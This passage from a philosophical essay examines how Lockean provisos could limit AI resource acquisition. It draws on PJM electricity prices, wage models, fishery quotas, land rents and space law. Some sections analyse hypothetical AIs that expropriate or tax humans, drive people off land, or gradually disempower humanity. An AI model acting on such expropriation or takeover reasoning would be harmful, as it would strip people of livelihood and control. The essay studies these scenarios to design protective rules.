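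Most versions of the proviso don't protect the lodger either, because they limit only the taking of unowned things, and the firms bought what they use from its owners. Nozick applies his proviso to purchases too, but he relies on rising prices to restrain buyers, and rising prices are what harm the lodger.

### Electricity prices in PJM

The best-measured current case of this kind is probably the effect of data centres on PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. The buyers are firms that build and run data centres, not autonomous AIs, and much of the computing in their buildings is unrelated to AI.

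PJM pays for electricity and, separately, for capacity, which means paying power stations in advance to be available when demand is highest. It sets the capacity price by auction, using a forecast of demand, so a data centre can raise the price before it is built.

Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 in the same months of 2025, according to the independent market monitor's *Market Monitor Report* (Monitoring Analytics, August 2026). Without the data centres' effect on capacity costs, it would have cost $106.05, a difference of $10.48, or 9% of the price. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed all of this on. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of the electricity itself and on transmission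 costs.

Much of the year's increase has other immediate causes. About two thirds came from the energy part of the price, which the $10.48 doesn't cover. In the first half of the year, 45% of the rise in energy prices came from a penalty that enters the price when PJM lets a transmission line exceed its limit, and another 35% came from fuel. Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often triggered the penalty wrongly, by first lowering the limits on its lines.

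The effect on capacity costs is larger. In a July presentation, Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four. It also said that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

People disagree about how to divide the blame for higher capacity prices. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reported in January that the usual explanations were new data centres and the closure of old power plants. The monitor's analysis of the auction before last found that forecasts of speculative data-centre demand had raised prices by 61%, and existing and committed data centres by only 4%. Utility Dive put the cost of forecast demand beyond existing data centres at $21.3 billion out of $47.2 billion over three auctions.

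Those forecasts may be much too high. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, noted that utilities had asked PJM to plan for 32 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2028. At roughly $30 billion a gigawatt, building those data centres would cost about a trillion dollars in PJM's territory alone. If the forecasts are too high, customers have been paying for a shortage that data centres may never cause.

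The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) calls data centres the main source of the risk to supply but also faults PJM's market design. It found that prices set for one year at a time don't attract enough investment in new power plants. This weakens the economists' usual reply that high prices will bring more supply.

The case shows that one can estimate a price effect on third parties by comparing their costs with what they would have been without a whole class of buyers. Removing one taker at a time doesn't make that comparison. The case doesn't show that data centres have priced anyone out of necessities, and a higher electricity bill is much less serious than starvation.

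Based on the estimate, Monitoring Analytics proposes a separate capacity auction for data centres, so that they pay for their own supply and don't raise other customers' costs. In effect, it would treat a pecuniary externality as something the market's rules should prevent.

### When wages fall too

The lodger could afford $6 a unit if she earned more, but AI may also reduce what she earns. Matthew Barnett made this argument in January 2025 in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

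> Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. Each exponent is positive. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is a · Y / L.

If AGI can do any job, deploying it is like adding workers. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a, b and c, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage to about 6% of its original level. If AGI also builds a thousand times as much capital, the wage still falls to half its original level, because land has not grown. Technology would have to become twice as productive to restore the wage.

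At half her old wage, the lodger could buy only 1,667 units at $6, a third of what she needs. The two effects can have the same cause. In Barnett's example, land that could grow food can also hold computer hardware, so a growing population of AGIs bids up the price of land, and a person can't earn enough to eat.

In an economy with only human workers, hunger eventually puts a floor under wages, because starving people stop working and labour becomes scarce. That floor disappears if AGIs can do the work for less energy than a person needs. Comparative advantage doesn't replace the floor because, as Barnett points out, it implies that both sides can gain from trade, not that the weaker side's gain will buy enough food.

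He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't derive these odds from the formula. In setting them, he allows for rapid technical progress, laws that protect human jobs, and customers who prefer to deal with people. He thinks technology may keep wages up for many years but not forever, since productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

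The result depends heavily on the fixed factor. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and that output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labour. More AI then doesn't make a person's hour less productive, but a wage tied to the cost of computing need not cover food. If the computing power that could replace the lodger is worth $2,000 a year, she can expect to earn about that much, which buys 333 units at $6 each.

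Barnett's prediction is about wages, and he is broadly optimistic about people's welfare. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, partly because people also have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. But the lodger has no investments, so she would depend entirely on what other people or the state gave her.

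### Losing influence as well as income

Whether anyone gives her anything depends on who has influence, and that could change too. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI staging a takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people are less able to make them.

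They cite related work by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describe companies handing control to AI systems because automated firms act faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a version in which automated industries together become able to sustain an economy that needs no people, and humanity dies. This could happen without any single contract crossing anyone's boundary.

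This argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every role, that institutions will follow their incentives when people object, and that people fail to coordinate in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and says that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That could be a weakness, since a decline bad enough to ruin people might also close the chip factories and power stations that the AIs depend on. But if the decline were uneven, the industries that served AI could keep running while those that served people closed.

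### Would a stronger party leave something?

One case for optimism doesn't rely on AI caring about anyone. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants zinc and gives no weight to human welfare, while people own and produce the zinc. If people can punish theft, the AI trades for the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival AI, it takes less so that they will stay. If people can neither punish it nor flee, it still has a reason to tax them lightly enough that they keep producing.

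Suppose it can take 100 units of zinc now by stealing everything, after which discouraged people produce only 10 a year for it to take. Alternatively, it can tax them 30 a year indefinitely. With δ as the value it puts today on a unit that arrives next year, taxing is at least as good if

> δ · (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 30

which gives δ of at least 0.78. Thompson thinks an AI that can live indefinitely will probably be patient enough. He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

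Even an AI with only one chance to steal might trade, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, and people could refuse to produce more than they need until it paid in advance.

All this depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Suppose it can use the land itself and would get 60 a year after driving people off. The condition becomes δ · (100 − 60) ≥ 70, or δ of at least 1.75, which is impossible for an AI that prefers to have things sooner, so it does better by taking the land however patient it is. Thompson addresses this in a note by appealing to comparative advantage. That may be right about zinc mining, but is less convincing about a field that needs only solar panels.

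He also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But a stronger reason to pay doesn't give them anything the AI would accept.

In Thompson's model, trade is the best result for people, and the people who trade own the zinc. The lodger has none. An AI that always trades and never steals can still outbid her for food, and the sellers' gains don't help her unless some of the money reaches her.

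### Quotas and water shares

The most direct way to limit a total is a quota, which fisheries have long used. A limit on the total catch can protect the fish but still make boats race to catch them before the limit is reached. By the early 1990s, boats in Alaska's main halibut grounds were catching the year's limit in two or three days. In 1995 the government gave each eligible owner a tradeable share of the total, and the season grew to about eight months. A limit on the total that AIs take would also need to be divided into shares, or it would reward whichever system took resources fastest.

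Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries in 2008 and found that those with tradeable shares were about half as likely to have collapsed. Only 121 had such shares, but the result is still encouraging. Shares do less for people who start without one. Alaska gave them to established owners according to past catches, and newcomers mostly have to buy them. If water rights were allocated the same way, the AIs that drained the valley would get most of them.

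It also matters whether a share is a fixed amount or a fraction. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 and a later treaty promised 16.5 million acre-feet of water a year to seven American states and Mexico. Since 2000 the river has carried roughly 12 or 13 million. Users made up much of the difference by drawing on the reservoirs Lake Mead and Lake Powell, which were only about a quarter full in the summer of 2022.

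In Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, most water rights are to a share of whatever water is available, and officials announce each season how much water a share provides. This keeps total allocations within the supply. But in the worst years of the 2000s drought, some irrigators got no water from their shares. A share of the supply can't guarantee anyone a minimum, so a rule meant to protect drinking water has to set that water aside first and divide what is left.

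### Rents for everyone

Another approach lets people take a scarce resource but makes them pay everyone else for it. In *Locke and George on Original Acquisition*, Forrester connects this idea with Locke's proviso through the economist David Ricardo's law of rent. The rent on a piece of land is the difference between what it yields and what the same work would yield on the best land still free for anyone to use.

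In his example, a fixed amount of work produces 10 units on good land and 6 on poorer land. While good land remains free, nobody will pay to use somebody else's, so its rent is zero. Once people have claimed all the good land, its owners can charge 4 units, because a worker who refuses can produce only 6 on the poorer land. So rent stays at zero until takers no longer leave enough and as good for others. If an AI then took the poorer land too, leaving only land that yields 2, the rent on good land would rise to 8.

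Forrester thinks people who improve land own the value they add, but not the value of the land itself. He therefore supports the full tax on land values that the American writer Henry George proposed in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). Unlike a tax on buildings, this tax doesn't discourage building.

Pittsburgh taxed land more heavily than buildings for most of the twentieth century, and Forrester cites evidence that this helped the city, especially as its industry declined in the 1980s. The city dropped the policy in 2001, after a reassessment sharply raised many owners' land values. A tax on what AIs use would need frequent valuations too, and could meet the same resistance.

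Rents can protect people from high prices if the state shares them out equally. Suppose the lodger is one of 100 people in a region with a fixed supply of 1,000,000 units a year, each of which costs $1 to produce. At $6 a unit, the rent is $5 million, or $50,000 each. Her 5,000 units cost $30,000, so she can buy them without earning anything. At $10, her share rises to $90,000 and her bill to $50,000. Her share covers her bill at any price from $2 up.

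This works because her equal share of the supply is 10,000 units, twice what she needs. With 300 people, her share would be 3,333 units, and the dividend couldn't pay for 5,000 at any price. The same thing happens if AIs and their copies count as claimants.

Alaska runs a limited version. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. At $4 a unit, even the largest would buy the lodger only 821 units. The dividend also depends on politics, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. If people came to live on such payments, whoever controlled the payments would have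 a great deal of power.

### Reserves and the Outer Space Treaty

A reserve puts part of a resource off limits to takers, whatever they offer to pay. The largest existing ban on appropriation is Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

No country has since gained recognised title to any part of the Moon. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them, where satellites stay over one spot on the ground, but other countries didn't accept the claims.

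The ban limits use less than it limits ownership. The treaty leaves space free for all countries to explore and use, and an American law of 2015 lets citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own the fish but not the ocean. Lawyers dispute whether these laws are consistent with Article II. If they are, an AI could grind up an entire asteroid and sell the metal without ever claiming the asteroid, much as the AI in the village burned a wood it didn't own.

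Reserves can protect the use of a resource as well as ownership of it. In 1988 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, adopted a plan that reserves a position in geostationary orbit, with radio frequencies, for each member country. Positions outside such plans mostly go to whoever files first. A drawback of the reserve is that many countries have never launched a satellite to use their positions, but a country that arrives late still has a place for one.

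### How much sunlight to leave

A useful reserve can be very small. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Suppose many AIs eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors. If each may take up to 1% of the sunlight, a hundred of them could leave the Earth dark. A reserve would instead forbid all of them to block sunlight headed for the Earth, while still letting them collect more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output.

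The reserve has to protect the quality of what people receive as well as the amount. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would eventually give off the energy they absorbed as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would get about as much energy from this heat as it now gets from the Sun. Together with normal sunlight, that would roughly double the energy the Earth receives, which would be disastrous. So the AIs would also have to direct their waste heat away from the Earth, which would leave people sunlight as good as before in Locke's sense.

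The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees with people who conclude from numbers like these that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because they would have so much else to use. He argues that a sacrifice being small isn't a reason to make it. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing. The same tiny fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight, because they would have to produce something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the light itself. Thompson's argument ran into the same problem.

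Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't give an AI a motive to spare us. An AI would give up little by sparing us, and that might matter if it cared about people very slightly, as another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, has suggested it could. But then its caring would protect us, and the small sacrifice would only mean that a little caring was enough.

What a rule should require of an AI doesn't depend on what the AI would choose to do. We don't usually drop a rule because some of the people it covers would prefer to break it. How much an AI must give up to comply does bear on whether the rule is too demanding, but this rule requires very little, less than a billionth of the Sun's output to keep everyone on Earth alive. Designers would still have to build AIs that follow it, or somebody would have to be able to enforce it.

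Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, defend a general version called "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everybody in the world an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1% would matter much more than going from 0.1% to 10%. They calculate that a guaranteed income of $40,000 for everyone would take 5% of world output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. They want policy to guarantee such a floor in advance, rather than relying on wealth alone to produce it.

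### Dividing what nobody has claimed

One could also divide the unclaimed resources of space before anyone takes them. Inheritance Day, a proposal usually credited to the engineer Eric Drexler, would give everyone alive on a chosen date an equal share. An AI that wanted an asteroid would then have to buy or rent it from people, including the lodger.

If about eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would own roughly two thousand times as much power as all of humanity now uses. Fewer than four of those shares would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

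No government has tried this in space, but Russia did something similar with state-owned industry. From 1992 it gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in companies. Inflation was severe, and few people knew what their vouchers might be worth. Many sold them cheaply or put them into funds that later collapsed, while managers and well-connected investors built up large holdings. An AI would likewise know far more than the lodger about an asteroid's value, and if she were hungry, she might sell her whole share for a few years' food.

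Letting people rent out their shares but not sell them would help with this. It would not help anyone born after the date, unless the shares passed to children or the state kept some back. For digital minds, Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule that could limit the problem by requiring anyone who wants to create one to first set aside enough resources to support it. An AI could then make only as many copies of itself as it had the resources to support, and those copies would have no claim on other people's shares.

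Equal division can also include a reserve that nobody owns. If the sunlight that falls on Earth were in that reserve, nobody could sell it, and it would still reach the fields of people who had sold their shares of everything else.

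## Does a proviso turn a boundary criterion into a distributive one?

Inheritance Day would give every person a share of space, while a reserve of sunlight would leave open who gets everything else. Both go beyond asking whose boundaries an AI has crossed. This may bother people who like boundary criteria, since part of the appeal is that an AI could follow one before anyone had settled how much each person should have. If even a mild Lockean proviso requires settling that first, adding one gives up much of the appeal.

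Whether it does depends on what "distributive" means. One can test for it like this:

A criterion is distributive if two histories with the same boundary crossings can get different verdicts because of who holds how much.

In one history of the village, the AI fences one of the four unowned fields, and in another it fences all four. It touches nobody in either, so a rule that counts only crossings must treat both histories the same. A proviso that requires the AI to leave the villager somewhere to gather food lets it fence one field but not four, so the proviso is distributive by this test.

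### The argument in steps

The same reasoning applies to provisos in general:

1. A proviso permits a taking only if it leaves nobody worse off than some baseline.
2. To find out whether someone is worse off, we need a measure of how people fare.
3. By any reasonable measure, how a person fares depends partly on what she holds or may use.
4. Two takings can cross no boundaries and still leave her with different amounts to hold or use.
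5. So a proviso can permit one of these takings and forbid the other because of what she has left.

Someone could resist step 2 by appealing to consent. A surgeon doesn't have to work out what a patient's arm is worth to her, because he can ask whether he may operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* uses a broken forearm to explain Nozick's similar point that the best way to find out how much money would make up for an injury is to see what the person would accept beforehand. That means forbidding anyone to break her arm until she agrees. Lawyers call this protection by a property rule. Under a liability rule, people may go ahead without asking, provided they pay enough.

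Nozick's proviso gives the villager only a liability rule. The AI can fence her fields without her consent as long as it compensates her for the loss, so somebody has to measure the loss. If the AI needed her consent, nobody would have to measure the loss, but she could veto every enclosure, which Cohen (1986) calls joint ownership.

Step 3 is hard to avoid, because even a measure limited to her pulse and weight would change when she has nothing to eat.

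A proviso therefore does make a boundary criterion distributive, but that does not make the criterion a plan for distributing resources. In many countries, a creditor may not seize a debtor's bed or cooking pots. This rule is also distributive, because whether a seizure is legal depends on what the debtor would have left, but nobody would call it a plan for distributing household goods.

### Triggers and aims

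Holdings trigger the rule about beds, but the rule doesn't aim at any particular distribution of them. A law that gave every household the same number of beds would. Nozick relied on a similar distinction when he said that his proviso was not an end-state principle, meaning one that judges a distribution only by how much each person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such principles with three possible distributions of income:

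| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total will choose D2. An egalitarian will choose D1, and so will a follower of Rawls, because the lowest income in D1 is higher than the lowest in D2 or D3. But a table of incomes doesn't show that A is B's slave in D2, with C as the overseer, that B and C still exploit A like a slave for one week a month in D1, or that A is free in D3. Anybody would want to know this before choosing. Nozick concluded that justice depends on how people came to hold what they have.

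Under his proviso, the verdict depends on how people came to hold what they have, as well as on what they hold. For example, the proviso limits what the owner of the last water hole may charge if the hole survived a drought by luck, but not if the owner's precautions saved it.

Nozick defends another of his principles in the same way. He thinks people who forbid someone's risky activity for their own safety must compensate that person for the disadvantages the ban causes. He says in a note that this doesn't commit him to a favoured pattern of holdings, because the compensation removes only those disadvantages, and the duty to provide it comes from imposing the ban.

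We can test whether a rule is distributive by changing the cause of a loss. If locusts eat Bea's crops and the AI has taken nothing, Nozick's proviso requires nothing of the AI, but a rule that everyone should have at least 30 units a year still requires somebody to help her.

Nozick's best-known objection to such aims involves the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The example starts from whatever distribution you think is just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, which gives him $250,000. Everyone spent their own money as they liked, but the original distribution is gone, and a state would have to keep interfering to restore and maintain it.

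This objection mostly doesn't apply to the proviso, since fans who pay Chamberlain a quarter for a good evening are no worse off. But if he uses the money to buy every water hole in a desert, each from a willing seller, the proviso limits what he may do with them. Widerquist argues that Nozick's proviso violates his own principle of justice in transfer, and *The Lockean Proviso* (2020) finds "a serious conflict" between the proviso and the rest of Nozick's theory. They conflict probably in part because Nozick otherwise judges a holding by its own history, while the proviso can make one owner's rights depend on what happens to other people's wells.

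Rawls replied to Nozick that a state can avoid surprising people by announcing its rules in advance. With a 70% tax, Chamberlain would keep $75,000 of his windfall, and he would have known this before the game. A company could likewise find out what its AI will owe the residents before it encloses a valley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers for Nozick that circumstances change unpredictably, so the rules would have to change too. That is a fair reply, but a proviso that starts to limit an owner during a drought is also hard to predict.

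### Powers instead of shares

Mack probably has the best case for saying that a proviso limits acts rather than distribution, because he bases the proviso on self-ownership. In Rodgers's adaptation of one of Mack's examples, Adam legitimately owns a magic wand, and whenever Zelda is about to use something, he waves the wand to move it out of her reach. He never touches her. He may also end up holding only the wand, so it would be odd to say that he wronged her by having too much.

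On Mack's account, Adam owns the wand but may not use it this way, just as owning a knife doesn't entitle him to stab her. Mack also doubts that anyone can compare holdings in a modern market with holdings in a state of nature, asking, "How many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy?"

Still, Zelda's powers depend on what is left for her to use. If Adam's wand works on one object in a hundred, she can use the others and hardly notice, but if it works on all but one, she is in serious trouble. Adam treats each object the same way in both cases, and only the number left for Zelda differs. A distributive condition therefore triggers Mack's proviso. If *The Self-Ownership Proviso* is right that self-ownership can't support such a limit, Mack also needs another reason for it, and concern about what people have left is an obvious candidate.

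Rodgers also warns that, without a baseline in the natural world, Mack's proviso might give some people a claim on what others produce. If Bea's claim is measured against the opportunities in a thriving market, it grows whenever her neighbours invent something useful, which wouldn't happen if it were measured against what she could have done in the unowned valley.

### How much the baseline gives away

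Cohen criticises how much Nozick's proviso depends on comparing people's welfare. He imagines enclosing a common beach and charging a dollar a day to use it. He picks up the litter every night and perhaps dyes the sand in attractive colours, so that everyone would rather pay for a day there than have a free day on the old beach. This satisfies Nozick's proviso, but the same enclosure at the same price would violate it if the bathers hated the colours enough.

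Nozick can't avoid questions about consequences by appealing to rights, because those rights depend on the consequences. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) notes that Nozick dismisses end-state arguments and doesn't try to show that his favoured changes would make everyone better off than they are now, yet he introduces the proviso only a few pages later.

Nozick's claims about the productivity of private property are also disputable. The economist Hal Varian argued that market socialism, or a "people's capitalism", can be even more productive under certain conditions. Cohen says this is irrelevant only if we may compare capitalism solely with an unorganised commons, and he sees no good reason for that restriction.

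How much a proviso distributes depends on its baseline. If all ten residents of Bea's valley are in her position, Nozick's baseline of 10 units each gives them first claim to 100 of the valley's 1,000 units and leaves 900 to whoever takes the land. A decent minimum of 30 each raises their claim to 300, and Spafford's baseline, the world without the AI, raises it to 600. An equal share of 100 each covers all 1,000. As the baseline rises, the proviso changes from a limit on taking into a division of the valley. Nozick can fairly say that his version doesn't aim at any distribution, but Cohen can reply that leaving 900 units to whoever comes first is also a decision about distribution.

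The legal scholar Barbara Fried supports Cohen's side with a different argument. According to *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* (2015), a reply to her, she holds that owners have a right to the physical things they own but not to the "surplus value" that scarcity adds. Suppose the AI has the only well, and sells a barrel of water for 11 units that costs it 1 to pump. If there were plenty of other wells, it could charge only about 1. On Fried's view, the AI has no right to the other 10, because it can charge them only when other people have no water.

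Rodgers quotes Fried as saying that we leave enough and as good for others only when we take what isn't scarce. If so, wherever the proviso restricts anyone, scarcity also creates a surplus that someone will get. But Nozick's proviso doesn't take the whole surplus from the owner. If paying 3 units a barrel would leave Bea no worse off than a forager, the AI may charge 3 and keep 2. *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* argues that the Lockean and Nozickian principles Fried accepts don't support her conclusion. That seems correct, at least for Nozick's proviso.

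### Boundaries around things

One could also object that a boundary criterion is already distributive, because drawing boundaries around things settles who holds them. Hale points out that the law lets an owner withhold food by keeping everyone else away from it, which supports this objection.

By the test above, the objection fails. Under a boundary criterion, two histories with the same crossings always get the same verdict. But what counts as a crossing can depend on who owns what, so holdings can affect the verdict. If boundaries include property, the villager crosses one by picking beans in a field the AI owns, but not in a field nobody owns. Widerquist, borrowing from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, says that under a very unequal property system, people who own nothing are asked to respect other people's property because the owners would respect theirs if they had any.

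The objection is weaker for a criterion that covers only bodies and minds. Nozick wrote that things come into the world already attached to people who are entitled to them. Cohen replies that this is false of everything outside the body, because it all comes from materials that were once unowned. But Nozick's claim is close to true of body parts such as arms and livers. Protecting bodies does settle who has healthy kidneys, but people didn't get their kidneys by claiming them before others could, and an AI can't acquire more by acting quickly.

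So adding a proviso changes a criterion about bodies more than one that includes property, because a property criterion already allots things to people and the proviso only limits how it does so. A proviso also doesn't have to come with strong property rights. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the principles from which Gauthier derives property imply extensive liberties to use physical materials, but relatively few rights to stop others from interfering. On that view, the AI could plant the fields but might have little ground for complaint when the villager walked in among the rows.

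### Permission from everyone

Most of these views assume that leaving enough for others would justify fencing off land. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, denies this in his account of Immanuel Kant's views. When somebody claims a field, everyone else acquires a new duty to stay out, and we need to explain how one person can impose a duty on others just by acting. Leaving plenty of other fields makes the duty easier to bear, but doesn't explain why anybody has it.

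Simmons objects that people constantly create new duties for others, as when they take over a public tennis court to practise their serve or buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein answers that a public court already depends on a public authority with rules about access. Buying the stamp creates no new duty, because everyone already had to leave it alone when it belonged to the seller. Claiming unowned land is different, because others must then stay off it even when the owner is away.

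Kant's solution is that a claim binds others only if a public authority acting for everyone has given people the power to make such claims. Ripstein calls this "omnilateral" authorisation. It doesn't require each person's consent, because that would let anyone block anyone else's use of things. The authority has to decide what counts as taking control of land, so an AI with drones could not acquire ten thousand plots by staking them out unless staking were legally sufficient. The authority may also set land aside for future generations, but may not forbid all acquisition.

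This makes the verdict on the AI's fence depend on procedure. Two histories can match in both crossings and holdings and still get different verdicts, because the public authorised the fence in only one. Authorised enclosures of one field and of four might both be valid. The Kantian criterion is therefore not distributive in itself, but distribution matters again when the authority writes its rules. Kant thought the state must support the poor through taxes, since the property law it enforces would otherwise leave them dependent on the choices of the rich.

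Ripstein gives two further reasons for having a public authority. First, nobody is obliged to leave other people's belongings alone without some assurance that those people will do the same. Otherwise, someone with guard dogs and weapons could take his neighbour's goods while his own stayed safe. Second, nobody has to accept the other side's judgement in a dispute. An AI that decides for itself whether Bea is worse off is judging its own case, even if its figures are good.

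The Kantian view addresses the fence, but it has less to offer when the AI burns the village's wood. The fire changes what is left, as buying the stamp does, but it imposes no new duty on anyone. Ripstein says people violate no one's rights by using up or destroying things that nobody owns.

It is also unclear which actual institution speaks for everyone. Widerquist doubts that any theory will produce arrangements that no reasonable person could reject, and assumes that some dissenters will always have good objections. He thinks a majority that imposes its rules on them must keep seeking their actual agreement and protect their independence as far as it can, including through a guaranteed income.

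### Latecomers, a drought and a gift

Ten years after the enclosure, a girl is born in Bea's valley to parents who met while working for the AI. A boundary criterion gives her no complaint, because nobody has touched her or anything she owns. The residents might have agreed to the enclosure before she was born, but Ripstein points out that an agreement can bind later generations only if the people who made it had authority over them. He notes that Locke denied that a father's consent to a government binds his son.

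Nozick's proviso seems to cover the girl, since the fence keeps her out every day. But Rodgers reports Mack's objection that some people would never have been born without the market order we are judging. If the AI had not enclosed the valley, her parents would probably never have met. There is then no baseline to compare her life with, so it is hard to say that the enclosure made her worse off.

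One could ask instead how anybody born in the valley would have fared without the enclosure, and use Bea's 60 units. That seems the right answer, but like Rawls's difference principle, it compares positions in society rather than particular people. To protect latecomers, then, a proviso has to guarantee something to whoever is born there, not only make up for losses that someone has suffered.

The drought raises a different difficulty. When every well but the AI's runs dry, the AI is behaving as it did the week before, and nobody has crossed a boundary. The proviso now limits what the AI may do with its well, even though the only change is in what other people have. This is where the proviso looks least like a limit on acts. Mack can reasonably reply that his proviso covers how owners use their property, and that turning thirsty people away from a well is a way of using it.

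Werner, in *Self-ownership and non-culpable proviso violations*, discusses cases where people fall below the proviso's standard and nobody is at fault. He notes that part of the appeal of self-ownership is that it can explain why nobody may force a person to donate an organ. The drought could threaten that protection, because if a shortage is enough to limit the rights of whoever has the last well, it might also limit the rights of a man who, after an epidemic, is the only one whose blood contains an antibody that everybody needs. The best answer is that the AI took its well from a common stock, while the man never took his blood from one. This works only if the proviso stays tied to takings, as Nozick's is, since a general duty to relieve shortages would not protect the man.

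A Kantian authority could deal with the drought in advance by making emergency rationing a condition of holding any well. The AI would then be meeting a condition of its title when it shared the water.

Finally, suppose the AI gives Bea her 40 units a year as charity and may stop whenever it likes. She would receive the same amount if she had a right to it, so any rule that counts only units treats the two cases alike. On the Kantian view the cases are very different, because a Bea who relies on charity lives at the AI's discretion even if it never misses a delivery. Spafford's condition about waiving rights, in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, similarly depends on what an owner could do with its rights as well as what it does. Mack, as Rodgers quotes him, wants opportunities to be there "for the taking", with some assurance that they will stay there.

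More charity would not fix this. The AI could put 400 units for Bea into a store that she and her neighbours control. If the AI then stopped paying, she would have ten years to find another living.

### What each rule gives up

The table compares seven rules on five properties that make a rule easier to apply to a machine. The last five rows concern a limit a designer might add to the bare boundary criterion.

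| Rule | Needs no measure of welfare | Checkable locally | All can comply at once | Met by doing nothing | Ignores the pattern of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare boundary | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary plus property | Yes | With a register of titles | Not once owners have all the land | Yes | Ignores amounts but not owners |
| Nozick's proviso | No | No | If owners can undo their takings | Not in a drought | Above the baseline |
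| Mack's proviso | Yes, but needs a measure of powers | No | Usually | Not in a drought | While people can use their powers |
| A floor | If it is set in goods | Yes | Not in a severe shortage | No | Above the floor |
| Equal shares | If market value sets them | No | Yes | No | No |
| A fixed reserve | Yes | If it has a visible edge | Yes | Yes | Outside the reserve |

The boundary criteria need no measure of welfare because people can consent to a crossing or refuse it. Nozick's proviso needs one because the AI may take resources first and compensate people afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a complaint under the proviso depends on a net loss of "utility or welfare". An inspector can check a floor of three litres of water a day with just a measuring jug, but whoever chose three litres had to think about welfare. Steiner's equal shares need market prices and Otsuka's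 need a measure of well-being, but a designer can state a reserve in litres or hectares.

An auditor can check a rule locally if she has to look only at the AI's act and the people near it. That is usually enough for a rule against harming people's bodies, although some harms travel far or take years to appear. To check Nozick's proviso, she also has to know about every other water hole and how people would fare in a world without property, and Varden would add the latest scientific knowledge. Mack makes the task easier by presuming that a market leaves people enough to do unless there is a monopoly or cartel, but she can't detect a cartel by inspecting one property. To check a floor, she only has to visit each house. To check equal shares, she has to value the whole valley and count everyone with a claim. She can see whether the AI has entered a marked hillside, but to protect 300 cubic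 metres of groundwater a day she has to read every meter in the valley.

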